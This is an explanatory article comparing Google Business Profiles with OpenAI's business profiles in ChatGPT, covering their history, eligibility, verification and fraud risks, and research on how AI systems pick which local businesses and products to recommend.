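# ChatGPT business profiles and Google Business Profiles

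## Business listings in Google and the launch of profiles in ChatGPT

A Google Business Profile is a free listing that a business uses to manage its details in Google Search and Google Maps, such as its address, opening hours and telephone number. The listing also shows photographs and reviews. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI launched a similar service in beta, Businesses in ChatGPT, which lets companies claim a profile, correct their details and see how often ChatGPT mentions them. Some can also run a Business Agent, an AI agent that answers the company's customers using material the company supplies.

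Some reporters presented the launch as a challenge to Google. How much it can challenge Google depends partly on which businesses are eligible for a listing. Google accepts only businesses that deal with their customers in person, with a few exceptions, while OpenAI also accepts sellers that operate only online.

### What a Google Business Profile is

Google's help page *Business Profile* describes the product as a tool for creating and managing free listings, so that people can find a business when they search locally. A business's details can appear in Google's ordinary search results, Maps and Google Earth when someone searches for its name or its category, such as "coffee shop". Category searches matter more to a business that wants new customers, because people who haven't heard of it won't search for its name. Owners can change their hours, add photographs and reply to reviews, according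 to Google's instructions for Maps and Search.

Under Google's guidelines, a business qualifies for a Google Business Profile if customers can visit its premises or if it travels to them, so a plumber who works from home qualifies. Google tells such businesses to hide the home address and give a service area instead, normally within about two hours' drive of their base. A rented mailing address where nobody works does not count as a location. A desk in a co-working space counts only if the business puts up clear signs, staffs the space during business hours and receives customers there.

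Google decides these cases by one eligibility rule, which requires a business to have in-person contact with customers during its stated hours. It makes exceptions for cash machines and some delivery-only kitchens, among others, and it excludes brands, artists and "other online-only businesses". A company that sells candles only through its website therefore cannot have a profile. It can instead list its products on Google through Merchant Center, a separate service to which sellers send a product feed, meaning a file or connection that supplies their product, price and stock data.

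Only the owner or an authorized representative may manage a profile, and Google verifies that person first. A profile is claimed once Google has verified its manager. Many listings have never been claimed, because Google lists places without waiting for their owners.

### From the Local Business Center to the present name

That arrangement goes back at least to September 2009, when Google launched Place Pages for more than 50 million places around the world and filled them with information from across the web. Owners could use a tool called the Local Business Center to claim their page, then correct it and add to it. By 20 April 2010, when Google (2010) renamed the tool Google Places, four million businesses had claimed their pages. That was fewer than one page in twelve, though the 50 million places also included museums, schools and parks.

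The 2010 version already had much of what OpenAI would offer sixteen years later. A dashboard showed owners how many times people had found the business on Google, which keywords they had used and which areas they had travelled from. For $25 a month, businesses in a handful of American cities could also buy a "Tag" that made their free listing stand out. Google also introduced service areas and the option of a private address that day, which made the plumber's arrangement possible.

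In June 2014 the service became Google My Business, which Google (2014) introduced as a free way for companies to find customers and keep in touch with them. In a parallel post for advertisers, Google (2014) explained that owners could now update their details in one place for Search, Maps and Google+, its social network at the time. The present name, Google Business Profile, dates from 4 November 2021, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Business Profile Manager Logo Now Live* (2021).

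The 2021 change also moved editing for the owner of a single shop into the products where customers read the listing. Google wanted businesses with one listing to edit it directly in Search or Maps, as a contributor explained in Search Engine Land's *Google My Business now known as Google Business Profile*, and kept the old web console mainly for companies with many locations. It also planned to retire the separate phone app in 2022, according to 9to5Google's *Google renames 'My Business' to 'Business Profile'*.

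The value of a listing to a local business is less certain than the trade's enthusiasm suggests. During the Google My Business years, Google reported that the average well-maintained listing drew five times as many views as listings that no owner had claimed. That figure is at least five years old, and the two groups probably differed in other ways. A busy restaurant has more reason to maintain its listing than a locksmith about to retire, and would attract more views anyway. A clearer reason to keep a listing accurate is that customers who see the wrong closing time in Maps may arrive after the business has closed.

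### Two kinds of discovery, and the products that serve them

Local discovery means finding a business that serves a particular place, such as a dentist in Leeds who opens on Saturdays. Commercial discovery means finding a product or a seller to buy from, wherever the seller is based, such as when someone looks for an electric toothbrush under £60. Google built its Business Profiles for local discovery. The distinction is less clear for physical shops, because retailers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland can have Google show their in-store products on the profile automatically.

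Both kinds of search now often end in AI-written text. Google has three products that produce it, and they differ mostly in where the user sees it.

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places among its ordinary search results. An ordinary search can produce one. A business can appear in the summary, in the results around it, or in both.

AI Mode is Google's conversational form of search. Its main answer is text written by AI, whereas an AI Overview is an addition to a page of results. Users can also ask follow-up questions. For example, after asking for dentists in Leeds who open on Saturdays, they can ask which ones treat nervous patients.

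Ask Maps is the conversational feature of Google Maps. Users can ask in an ordinary sentence for, say, a quiet café near the station with room for a pushchair, while an older map search would have needed a category and a filter. Of the three, it is the most closely connected to the Business Profile, since Maps is one of the two places where owners manage their listings.

ChatGPT can also use web search to answer questions about businesses. It looks up web pages while composing the answer and links to them. Without search, it relies on what its model learned in training, which is unreliable for current details such as opening hours. A business can appear in a search-based answer without having dealt with OpenAI. The November launch added a profile that users can open when a business comes up.

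### The launch, from August to late November 2026

The first public sign of business profiles in ChatGPT was a screenshot that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst, posted on LinkedIn. It showed a banner inviting companies to claim their business in ChatGPT. Schwartz (2026) reported it on Friday 6 November in *OpenAI Creating ChatGPT Tools For Business For Analytics & Citations*. Kaziukėnas had seen an early version of the feature in August, when it was open only to businesses that had verified their ownership, for example by connecting a store on the e-commerce platform Shopify. The banner advertised a count of the conversations in which ChatGPT mentioned the business, a way to keep products and details current, and a "business agent" to answer customers' questions. All three became available four days after Schwartz's report.

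OpenAI began testing a paid form of business agents before it announced the free one. According to *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026), tests of these Sponsored Agents began in September. A Sponsored Agent is a business's agent used as the destination of a paid placement in ChatGPT.

OpenAI announced the beta on Tuesday 10 November. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* describes it as a new way for businesses to connect with the 1.2 billion people who, by the company's own count, use ChatGPT each week. The offering has two main parts. Business Hub, where a company claims and edits its profile and views its figures, is open to eligible businesses wherever ChatGPT operates. Business Agents are for eligible e-commerce and online-service companies in the United States. Both were free at launch, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI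 Launches Businesses In ChatGPT*.

Schwartz (2026) reported the same day, in *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live*, that a company can prove it owns its profile by answering a text or call to its main number, or by changing a setting on its web domain. The telephone method would suit a dentist as well as an online shop. A dental practice in Leeds can ask for a profile, but its country and its trade each exclude it from the first round of agents.

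Outsiders soon began trying the tools. By 23 November, Sterling (2026) had gone through verification, which included a second identity check. In *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs*, Sterling called the process fairly simple, with some friction, and linked to a first look at the agent builder that search consultant Lily Ray had posted on LinkedIn. A look at the builder shows what a business sees when it sets up an agent, but not how the agent performs with customers.

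### How reporters described the launch

The most combative wording came from the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, which ran Lacsina's article under the headline *ChatGPT takes on Google with new business profiles*. The headline implies a deliberate challenge. In the article, Lacsina wrote that the launch "puts OpenAI in more direct competition with Google", which could happen without either company intending it, and "more" implies that they were already competing. Lacsina's opening paragraph is milder still, describing ChatGPT only as moving "closer to Google's business search services".

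Lacsina gives reasons for seeing a rivalry. Google's profiles let companies manage what appears about them in Search and Maps, and OpenAI is taking a similar approach in ChatGPT, where people increasingly research products and compare services. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI also dropped an experiment that let users complete purchases within ChatGPT, and it has turned to helping businesses become easier to find, which is the purpose of Google's listings. The rivalry is a reasonable inference, but it is Lacsina's own, and the article quotes nobody from OpenAI or Google about it.

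The Spanish marketing site Reason Why compared the two products without presenting the launch as a fight with Google. The headline of its article, *OpenAI lanza perfiles de empresa en ChatGPT*, goes on to describe OpenAI as moving closer to the Google Business model, and the article adds that the launch directly recalls Google Business Profile. Its unnamed writer says the difference is that ChatGPT's profiles appear in a conversation instead of a list of results. The article also reports remarks by Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetization, on how the company will check who owns a profile, but they do not concern Google.

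Sterling, who writes for the local-search research firm Near Media, found the profiles "conceptually similar" to Google's and coined the name "ChatGBP", after GBP, the trade's abbreviation for Google Business Profile. Sterling also called Business Hub a light version of Google Search Console, the free service that shows website owners how their pages perform in Google's results. Schwartz had made only the Search Console comparison on 6 November, when the news was that a banner promised figures. The profile resembles a Google listing, and the figures resemble a Search Console report.

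Other reporters kept Google out of their headlines. Moore (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively*, presented the news to shoppers. Constantin treated it as a further step into advertising. OpenAI's advertising business had passed an annual run rate of $1 billion in August and had since gathered 100,000 advertisers. In this view, OpenAI wants the money that companies spend on marketing, and free profiles are a way to attract those companies.

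The four section headings in OpenAI's announcement cover claiming a business, understanding how people engage with it, adding agents, and building "a home for businesses in ChatGPT". Neither these headings nor the company's X post announcing the beta mentions Google. OpenAI's product page, *Businesses in ChatGPT*, invites owners to shape how they "show up", without mentioning a competitor. A company may prefer not to name a rival, so the omission reveals little about OpenAI's intentions, but it does mean that the talk of taking on Google began with reporters. The closest OpenAI comes to such talk is a plan, reported by Lacsina, to extend the business features to more markets and industries, for which it gave no dates.

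## What a business controls by claiming a profile

Google and OpenAI both keep profiles of businesses that never asked for one. Owners can claim their profile for free on either platform and correct its details, but claiming gives them more control on Google. A Google Business Profile normally shows the opening hours the owner entered, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answer and may take the hours from somewhere else.

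### Which businesses can claim a profile in ChatGPT

Business Hub is open to only some kinds of business in Britain. According to OpenAI's help page, an eligible online business may see an option to add itself, but "Local stores and restaurants can currently claim only an existing U.S. listing." A Leeds company that sells candles only through its website could therefore claim a profile, but a café there could not. A café in Chicago could claim one if ChatGPT already listed it.

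The Leeds dentist is harder to categorize, because a dental practice has premises but is neither a store nor a restaurant. *How to claim your business in ChatGPT* (Komando, 2026) cites reports from early testers that storefronts with a physical location may be put on a waiting list, so the dentist should probably expect to wait.

Outside the United States, ChatGPT's eligibility rules are nearly the opposite of Google's, which exclude online-only sellers. A British business is likely to qualify for both profiles only if it sells both in person and online, like a bookshop with its own online store. Most British high-street businesses can't yet choose between the two.

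### Proving control of the business

OpenAI ties a business's claim to the ChatGPT account that makes it, and that account becomes the profile's administrator. In *How Crypto Companies Can Claim a ChatGPT Business Profile*, Stone (2026) therefore recommends using a work account that the company controls instead of an employee's personal account, because the company may have trouble getting its profile back if that employee leaves.

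The claimant then searches for the business in Business Hub. ChatGPT often already has a profile built from public listings, which the claimant can select. If the search finds nothing, an eligible online business can add itself.

Next comes proof that the claimant has some connection with the business. OpenAI has four methods and shows only those that apply:

- a code by text or call to the business's phone number
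- a code to a business email address
- a new record in the settings of the business's web domain
- a connection to the business's Shopify account.

The phone and email methods are quickest when the number or address matches the one on the public listing, according to Stone.

The domain method relies on the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that browsers use to find the computer that holds a website. Whoever controls a domain name can edit its DNS entry, usually through an account with the company that sold them the name or hosts their website. OpenAI gives the claimant a short line of text to add to that entry as a "TXT record", then checks whether the line is there. Anyone can read the record, but only someone with access to the domain's settings can add it. OpenAI also uses TXT records when a company verifies its domain for other purposes, such as managing who can join its ChatGPT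 workspace.

Stone warns that this check can fail because many DNS screens add the domain name automatically, so a claimant who pastes in the full name ends up with something like "candles.example.candles.example". The record can also take time to appear, and Stone advises checking again later instead of adding a second one.

OpenAI reviews the claim and emails its decision. Approval alone gives the claimant very little. The Indian business site Makhana Mornings, in *Claiming a business in ChatGPT is not buying visibility* (2026), notes that an approved claim doesn't bring the verified badge. The claimant also can't publish changes, connect a product feed or see any figures before completing a separate identity check.

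### The identity check and the blue check mark

Persona, an identity verification company, carries out this second check for OpenAI. The claimant needs a government-issued identity document. Stone adds that Persona may also ask for business registration papers or proof that the claimant can act for the business. The claimant opens the check with a QR code or a secure link, so there is no app to install.

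Map Observer's *ChatGPT Business Profile* (2026), a guide from a trade site about local search, describes a stricter version that requires a live video scan of the claimant's face and a business number, such as the Employer Identification Number issued by the US tax authority. The guide attributes this to unnamed practitioners and gives its last update as November 2024, two years before the product existed, so it should be treated with caution. Stone mentions registration papers only as a possibility, which suggests that Persona's requirements vary between claimants.

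The two guides also differ on shared access. Stone tells owners that they can add colleagues or an agency from the administrator's settings. Map Observer reports that profiles lack detailed permissions for managers and offer no easy way to transfer ownership. Both could be right if an owner can invite an agency but can't limit what it does. Either way, it is safer for the owner to claim the profile and then invite the agency.

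A business that passes receives a blue check mark on its profile and can start editing. Komando lists the editable details as the name, category, address or service area, hours, contact details, and products or services.

### Product feeds

A seller with twelve products can describe them by hand, but a retailer with 5,000 needs a product feed, which its stock system can usually produce.

OpenAI lets retailers upload feeds with prices and availability, and tells them that ChatGPT "may use this information to answer customer questions". If a shop cuts the price of an electric toothbrush from £65 to £55, an updated feed gives ChatGPT the new price, which meets the budget of a customer who asked for one under £60. But OpenAI doesn't promise that the answer will include the toothbrush, or that ChatGPT will use the feed rather than an old price on another website.

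A business can prove ownership of its profile by connecting a Shopify store. Makhana Mornings notes that a business doesn't need Shopify to make a claim, so a retailer that uses other software can verify by phone, email or DNS and upload a feed directly. Proving ownership through Shopify may not send the whole catalogue to ChatGPT, so it is sensible for a merchant to check Business Hub for the products and their current prices.

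Feeds matter for commercial discovery, but they are of little use to the Leeds dentist, who has no stock to report. The candle company can keep its contact details and catalogue together in Business Hub, whereas at Google it has only Merchant Center.

### How Google verifies a manager

Google also starts with a search for an existing listing. Google's *Set up a Business Profile* tells owners to create a profile if the business isn't on Google yet, or to claim the existing one if it is on Maps but unverified. An owner can do this in the Maps app by choosing to add a place and tapping "Is this your business?"

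Owners can correct the details on a Google Business Profile before verifying it, but the corrections become eligible to appear across Google only after verification, according to Google's *Sign up and verify your business*. On ChatGPT business profiles, claimants can't edit anything until they have passed OpenAI's identity check.

The bigger difference is in what each company checks. Google has traditionally sent codes by phone or by postcard to the business's address, and it can also ask for a video of the premises, sign or equipment. A postcard or video gives some evidence that the business exists at a given location. None of OpenAI's four methods does that, but its identity check gives better evidence of who the manager is. Map Observer calls OpenAI's process much more stringent than phone calls and postcards, which is fair only with regard to the manager's identity.

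### The two profiles, field by field

The table compares what an owner can manage on each platform. "Not listed" means that Komando and Stone don't mention the field among the details an owner can edit. OpenAI could add the field during the beta.

| Field | Google Business Profile | Profile in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Editable; hidden for businesses that only travel to customers | Editable |
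| Opening hours | Editable | Editable |
| Service area | Editable | Editable |
| Phone number | Editable | Editable |
| Photographs | Owner can add them | Not listed |
| Reviews | Customers write them and the owner can reply | No reply function listed |
| Posts | Owner can publish news and offers | Not listed |
| Products | Owner can add them; automatic display of in-store products in four countries | Editable, or supplied by product feed |
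| Prices and stock | Mainly through retail data, including Merchant Center | Product feed |

Google and ChatGPT give a business nearly equal control over the basic facts a customer needs before visiting. Google gives it much more control over the material that helps a customer choose between two similar places. For example, a restaurant can use Google to show its dining room, announce a Christmas menu and answer a complaint about slow service. There is no documented way for it to do any of this in ChatGPT.

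Komando explains that ChatGPT still gets information about a business from reviews and other websites after the owner claims its profile. A bad review on another site can therefore influence what ChatGPT writes about the restaurant. The owner would have to reply on that site and hope that ChatGPT uses the reply too.

### How far an owner's edits reach

Google's *Add or claim your Business Profile* says that owners can control how their business information "shows up on Google". That is a reasonable description for basic facts such as opening hours. If the dentist enters a closing time of 1 p.m. on Wednesdays, patients who open the listing will normally see 1 p.m. The control is not complete, because an owner can't delete an honest bad review and Google also accepts corrections from the public.

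OpenAI promises businesses less control than Google does. Makhana Mornings reports that under OpenAI's terms, a business controls the information it submits but has no exclusive control over the contents of its listing, and OpenAI can use other sources. Suppose the dentist gets a profile in ChatGPT and enters the same closing time, but an old directory still lists the practice as open until 5 p.m. ChatGPT has both times available when a patient asks. The new entry should help, but ChatGPT might still tell the patient 5 p.m.

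Komando advises owners to claim the profile and then track down the old listings. Komando also suggests that, before claiming the profile, the owner open a temporary chat, so that earlier conversations don't affect the answer, and ask ChatGPT for all the information it has about the business, including where each detail came from and which details are uncertain. The owner saves the answer and asks again after the update. One comparison proves little, because ChatGPT can word the same answer differently from one day to the next, but it is still the most direct way to check whether a wrong phone number is gone. OpenAI doesn't promise that claiming a profile will make ChatGPT recommend the business more often.

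### What "verified" means

Both platforms verify the person who manages the profile. On Google, verification means the manager has convinced Google that they own the business or may act for it. On ChatGPT, the blue check mark means someone showed they had access to the business's phone, email, domain or Shopify account, OpenAI approved the claim, and the person then passed an identity check.

Verification doesn't show that a business is good. Neither OpenAI nor Google inspects a dentist's work before verifying the practice, and neither confirms every closing time or price that a verified manager enters later. A verified manager can still forget to change the hours for Christmas.

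The distinction matters most where customers are already worried about fraud. Stone, who writes for cryptocurrency companies, expects people to ask ChatGPT whether an exchange is legitimate before they sign up, and recommends a verified profile as the clearest way to show ChatGPT which company is the real one. That is a sound reason to claim a profile in a trade full of copycat names. But a customer could easily take the blue check mark to mean the exchange is safe. Customers can still lose their money if an identified person runs the exchange badly or dishonestly.

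### Branches, sole traders, resellers and namesakes

ChatGPT's claiming process is designed for one claimant and one business, which makes it awkward for a chain with 200 branches. Claiming the main brand doesn't cover its other locations, according to Stone. A DNS record would show that head office controls the chain's website, but all 200 branches share that website, so the record can't show who runs the branch in Denver. A phone code could show that, but verifying every branch would take 200 calls. Franchises are harder still, because head office usually controls the domain while the local franchisee answers the phone, so each could pass a check for the same branch. Google has had much longer to deal with chains and lets a business with ten or more locations apply to verify them in bulk. Stone's seven steps for ChatGPT don't include a bulk option.

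A plumber with no website fits Google's rules well but may have trouble claiming a profile in ChatGPT. The plumber can't use the domain method and probably has no Shopify store, which leaves a code by phone or email. In Ohio, that code might be enough to claim the profile if ChatGPT already lists the business. A plumber in Leeds has no online business to add and no American listing to claim. The identity check could also be an obstacle, because a sole trader may have no registration papers. Map Observer raises the same concern about small firms with disorganized paperwork.

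A reseller might trade as "Acme Boots Outlet" without permission from Acme, the manufacturer. Its attempt to claim Acme's own profile should fail, because the code will go to Acme's phone or email and only Acme can edit Acme's domain. But the reseller can add its own online business instead, since it owns its domain, answers its own phone, and has a director with a genuine passport. None of those checks tests its right to the name. OpenAI's reviewers might notice the problem, but neither Stone nor Komando describes a trademark check. Google at least has a written rule that a business must use its real-world name, though that doesn't help much if the reseller already has "Acme Boots Outlet" on its shop sign.

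Two honest firms with the same name can both deserve verification. If a Crown Dental in Leeds and another in Bristol had different owners, a blue check mark on each would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a Leeds patient who asks ChatGPT about "Crown Dental" and gets the Bristol telephone number. The address, category and website have to distinguish the two practices, so both have good reason to fill them in fully. On Google, the map makes such a mix-up easier to spot.

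### Hijacked and false listings

A hijacker takes over the listing of a real business, perhaps to replace its phone number and collect its calls. Google lists places before their owners come forward, so a hijacker can try to claim any listing that is still unclaimed. Map Observer's guide says that hijacking has plagued Google for years and that OpenAI's checks prevent it. The guide gives no figures for hijacking on Google. It appeared only three weeks after the launch and includes no test results for OpenAI's checks, so the case for them rests on their design for now.

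That design should stop a stranger from taking over a business's profile. To take over a florist's profile in ChatGPT, a stranger would need access to the florist's phone, email, domain or Shopify account, and would then have to show Persona an identity document. Even a thief who had broken into the florist's email would have to use their own name or a convincing false one. Google's methods also make a takeover harder, but a code alone leaves less evidence of who used it.

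Insiders are harder to stop. A former employee, or a marketing agency that has fallen out with its client, may still have the password to the domain settings. Either could add a TXT record and then pass the identity check without lying. Only a demand for proof of authority would catch them, and Stone says Persona might ask for it. If profiles are hard to transfer, the florist could face a long dispute with OpenAI to get the profile back.

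A fraudster who invents a business doesn't need a victim's account to list it. For example, a call centre might list a dozen locksmiths at addresses where no locksmith works. OpenAI currently lets a local store claim an existing American listing but not create one, which would block the most obvious version of this fraud in ChatGPT. However, ChatGPT often builds its profiles from public listings, so a false locksmith already in a public directory could appear in ChatGPT too. The fraudster owns the phone number on that listing and would receive the code. The identity check would then be the main barrier, and a fraudster willing to use their real name, or pay to use someone else's, could get a blue check mark beside an invented shop. A postcard to the address or a video of the premises would be a better defence.

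Fraudsters can set up a false online shop even more cheaply, because a new domain and phone number cost very little and would really belong to them. The identity check is again the main obstacle. It might deter someone who opens a new shop every week under a new name, because they would have to show the same face and passport each time, but only if Persona or OpenAI compares claims with one another.

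The checks also give fraudsters something new to imitate. Stone expects owners to receive emails that warn that their ChatGPT listing faces suspension and include a link for "re-verifying" it, or that offer a top position in ChatGPT for a fee. An owner who has just sent Persona a photograph of a passport may not be surprised by a second request. Stone advises owners to type chatgpt.com into the browser and open Business Hub from there, and never to follow a link in a message.

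## How ChatGPT and Google choose which businesses to show

A café in Chicago can have a verified ChatGPT profile with the right address and hours and still never come up when someone asks where to get coffee. A listing means only that ChatGPT has an entry for the café, and an accurate description mostly helps people who already know its name. New customers come when the platform recommends the café to people who didn't ask for it by name.

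Claiming a profile gives the owner some influence over the listing and the description. Whether it also brings more recommendations depends on how ChatGPT selects businesses. OpenAI has published less about that than Google has about its local results.

### How Google ranks local businesses

Google ranks local results by relevance, distance and prominence, which Map Observer's *Optimizing for ChatGPT Local Citations* (2026) calls the "Big Three". Relevance is how well a profile matches the search. A restaurant whose category is "Italian restaurant" matches a search for Italian food better than one whose category is "restaurant". Google measures distance from the searcher, or from a place named in the search. Prominence is how well known the business is, which Google judges partly by links from other websites and by reviews. An owner can improve relevance in an afternoon by filling in the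 profile, but building prominence may take years, and the owner can change the distance only by moving the business.

Google doesn't publish how much each factor counts. The ranking is most visible in the "map pack", a box near the top of a results page that usually shows three businesses and a map.

Google describes AI Overviews and AI Mode in more general terms. Both can split a question into several searches, run them at the same time and write an answer from the results. When Google introduced AI Mode in March 2025, it said the product also draws on the company's own data about places and products. Google advises website owners who want to appear in AI answers to keep their Business Profile and Merchant Center details up to date. If someone asks AI Mode for a Leeds dentist who opens on Saturdays and is good with nervous patients, the Saturday hours could come from the profile and the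 rest from reviews or the practice's website. Google doesn't say how much weight it gives a profile compared with those other sources.

### Where ChatGPT gets its information

When OpenAI launched web search in ChatGPT in October 2024, it said the feature relied on outside search providers and material from partners. OpenAI also runs its own crawler, a program that fetches web pages so that ChatGPT can find and link to them.

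By December 2025, ChatGPT was also showing panels about local businesses. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* (2025) quotes one observer who said the panels drew on "first and third party data sources", meaning OpenAI's own data and other companies'. Another observer, Brad Brewer, changed a web address in a Google Business Profile, saw it change instantly in ChatGPT, and concluded that ChatGPT mirrors Google's listings. But the article's writer found a panel that didn't give the current address of the writer's office, which suggests it wasn't a live copy of Google's listing, unless that listing was also out of date. These are single, conflicting observations from almost a year before Business Hub opened.

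The pages that AI systems cite are better evidence. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) asked four systems, including an OpenAI model with web search, to recommend cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. Pitenin compared the 2,208 answers with a census of 4,776 venues, built mainly from Google's listings. Norly, which sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, funded and conducted the study. Pitenin published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, which left less room to adjust them in Norly's favour.

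The most-cited website across the four systems was that of a single venue, Finns Beach Club, with 5.3% of nearly 27,000 citations. The Honeycombers and Wanderlog, which publish travel guides and lists of recommended places, had 3.9% and 2.2%. Tripadvisor had 2.3% and Reddit 1.3%. Map Observer says that ChatGPT heavily favours "best of" lists over directories and profiles, but offers no data. Pitenin's figures suggest that such lists matter, though a venue's own website can matter more.

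The sources also vary by trade. For *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked an OpenAI model to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other providers in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. For nursing homes, 35.8% of its citations were to government websites, mostly Medicare's comparison service. For doctors, only 0.3% were, and the answers relied on appointment-booking sites and health systems' marketing pages. A dental practice's own website and booking pages may matter in the same way, but the study didn't cover dentists.

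Both studies used OpenAI's models through its developer interface (API), which may not have the same place data as the ChatGPT app. Pitenin calls Google's place listings a principal source for the four systems, but the citations don't establish that for OpenAI. The company has not disclosed:

- which companies supply its data on places, and whether any of it comes from Google
- how much distance, reviews and web pages each count when ChatGPT picks a local business
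- whether a claimed profile or a blue check mark affects the choice
- when details from a profile or product feed override different details elsewhere.

### "Italian restaurant near me, open now"

Suppose someone in Chicago searches Google for an Italian restaurant at 9:30 on a Monday evening. Google takes the location from the phone and looks for nearby profiles that match "Italian restaurant". It can leave out places listed as closed at that time, then rank the rest. Google has each restaurant's category, location and hours in one record, but the results can be wrong if the owner entered the wrong hours.

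ChatGPT first needs the user's location to interpret "near me". If the user hasn't shared a precise one, it may have only an estimate from the internet connection, which can place them in the wrong neighbourhood of the right city. It then searches for restaurants and writes a short answer. "Open now" is harder, because an article about Chicago's best Italian restaurants rarely gives Monday's closing times. ChatGPT needs a profile, the restaurant's website or a directory for those, and if the hours listed there are out of date, it could recommend a restaurant that has already closed for the day.

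Map Observer's *AI Local Search Optimization vs. Google Map Pack Guide* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT could also pass over a plumber three blocks away for a more distant one in a five-year-old "Top 10" list. That is possible because such lists stay online for years, but the guide includes no test of how often it happens.

The two platforms may show similar kinds of restaurants. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the OpenAI model's restaurant picks with a random sample from city inspection records and with Google Maps results for general restaurant searches. The typical restaurant in the inspection sample had 357 Google reviews. The median was 2.9 times as high for the model's picks with search on (about 1,000 reviews) and 4.8 times as high for Google Maps (about 1,700). Average ratings differed far less, with the model's picks 0.11 stars above the sample and Google's 0.17 above. Both therefore favour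 places with many reviews, Google more strongly, so a good new restaurant with 40 reviews would struggle on either.

### "Waterproof running shoes under $120"

Distance hardly matters for this search, so most of the information in a Google Business Profile hardly matters either. Google can match the search against the product data that shops send through Merchant Center. A Business Profile helps mainly if the runner wants to buy the shoes nearby today and a local shop lists its stock on Google.

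ChatGPT can read reviews and buying guides to decide which shoes to suggest, then check prices on shops' websites or in product feeds. It can get any part of the request wrong. Some sellers call a shoe "waterproof" when the manufacturer promises only "water-resistant". A guide may recommend a $150 model that was once on sale for $115, or the low price may apply only to one colour in size 13.

Dozens of shops may sell the same shoe, so ChatGPT also has to choose among them. In September 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT considered price, availability, quality and whether the shop was the product's primary seller. It also considered whether the shop offered Instant Checkout, part of the purchasing experiment that OpenAI has since dropped. A small retailer can't become the primary seller of another company's shoes, but it can keep its price and stock current in a feed.

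ChatGPT may not suggest smaller brands' products at all. Pitenin cites a 2026 audit by Jack and colleagues, who ran about 37,000 queries against a catalogue of 533 brands. Around half of the lesser-known brands never appeared. If ChatGPT behaves the same way with shoes, a perfect feed may do little for a brand that reviewers haven't noticed.

### Overlap between ChatGPT and Google

Map Observer's guide reports that only 31% of the businesses ChatGPT recommends for local searches are in Google's top three. This is the least reliable figure for overlap, because the guide attributes it to reports on the discussion site Reddit and doesn't say which searches people ran, in which cities or how often. The percentage can also make the overlap seem smaller than it is. If ChatGPT names five businesses, at most three can be in Google's top three, so the highest possible overlap is 60%.

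Pitenin provides a sounder comparison, though not with Google's map results. The study ranked the 20 venues that each of four AI systems recommended most often in a market with thousands of places. The OpenAI model's top 20 had between 10 and 14 venues in common with each of the other lists, including the one from Google's Gemini with Google Search. Only eight venues made all four lists. A café that does well in Gemini therefore has a fair chance, but no guarantee, of doing well in ChatGPT.

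### Answers that change when the question doesn't

Those top-20 lists combine hundreds of answers, and any single answer is much less stable. Pitenin put each question to the OpenAI model five times over a week, then scored pairs of answers by dividing the number of venues they shared by the number of different venues they named between them. Two lists of five score 0.25 if they share two venues and 0.43 if they share three. The OpenAI model averaged 0.29, so two answers to the same question would typically share only two or three names out of five. Gemini's answers were more consistent, at 0.45.

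Rewording a question without changing its meaning made the lists differ more, and Gemini's score fell to 0.30. When Pitenin repeated some of the questions two weeks later, the OpenAI answers were about as similar to the earlier ones as answers from the same week had been to one another. A café missing from one answer was therefore probably left out by chance and may well appear in the next. Pitenin argues that a single check of whether an AI system recommends a business mostly measures noise.

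Google's AI answers also vary. According to Pitenin's summary, Grossman and colleagues (2026) found that AI Overviews changed more between repeated searches than ordinary results did, and were more sensitive to small changes in wording. Checking a business's position in the map pack is fairly useful if the location stays the same, but the same check in an AI Overview is less useful.

### What sways the recommendations

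In Bali, 85.6% of venues were not recommended by any of the four systems in any answer. Among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, which are less likely to be marginal businesses, the share was still 72.6%.

Pitenin used a smaller sample of venues to look for what distinguished the rest. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the odds of being recommended were 1.92 times as high for venues with their own website and 1.54 times as high for those that listed their price level. Venues with more reviews and more mentions on other websites also did better. Average star rating made no detectable difference to whether a venue was recommended, but among recommended venues, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first.

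These findings are associations. A well-run restaurant is more likely to have a website and to attract writers and diners, so good management may explain the website's apparent effect. The finding that reviews matter is also convenient for a company that sells review management, although the finding about ratings is less convenient.

Experiments can separate these causes better. Pitenin describes one by Baig and colleagues (2026), who gave twelve AI models sets of hotels with randomly assigned features. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30. Ratings could matter that much because the models were given every hotel to choose from, whereas in Bali a venue first had to be among those the AI system was considering.

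Even a business in the pool may never be picked. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) gave five AI models a fixed list of 100 real restaurants for each of 304 American neighbourhoods. Each model had to pick ten restaurants for each of 320 invented users, who differed in age, income and other traits. That made 3,200 picks per neighbourhood, enough to choose every restaurant 32 times, but on average a model never chose 41.5% of them. Restaurants in neighbourhoods with more Yelp reviews were more likely to be picked at least once, so online attention seems to help even when the model already has the restaurant's name.

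The models also recommended different restaurants to different users. They picked places for the richest users that cost more than twice as much per transaction as those for the poorest. That may be sensible, but when Chen and colleagues gave every user the same budget, the richest still got places that cost $13.30 more. A restaurant's chances of being recommended may therefore depend partly on the information ChatGPT has or infers about the person asking.

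Web search also affects which businesses the model recommends. Ibrahim and Zaki asked the same model the same questions with search on and off. With search off, 18.3% of the financial advisory firms it recommended (among those the researchers could identify) had disclosed misconduct or other legal trouble to the American regulator. With search on, the figure fell to 1.7%, below the 5.1% for all registered firms. Without search, the model probably recalls the firms that people have written about most, and people write a lot about scandals.

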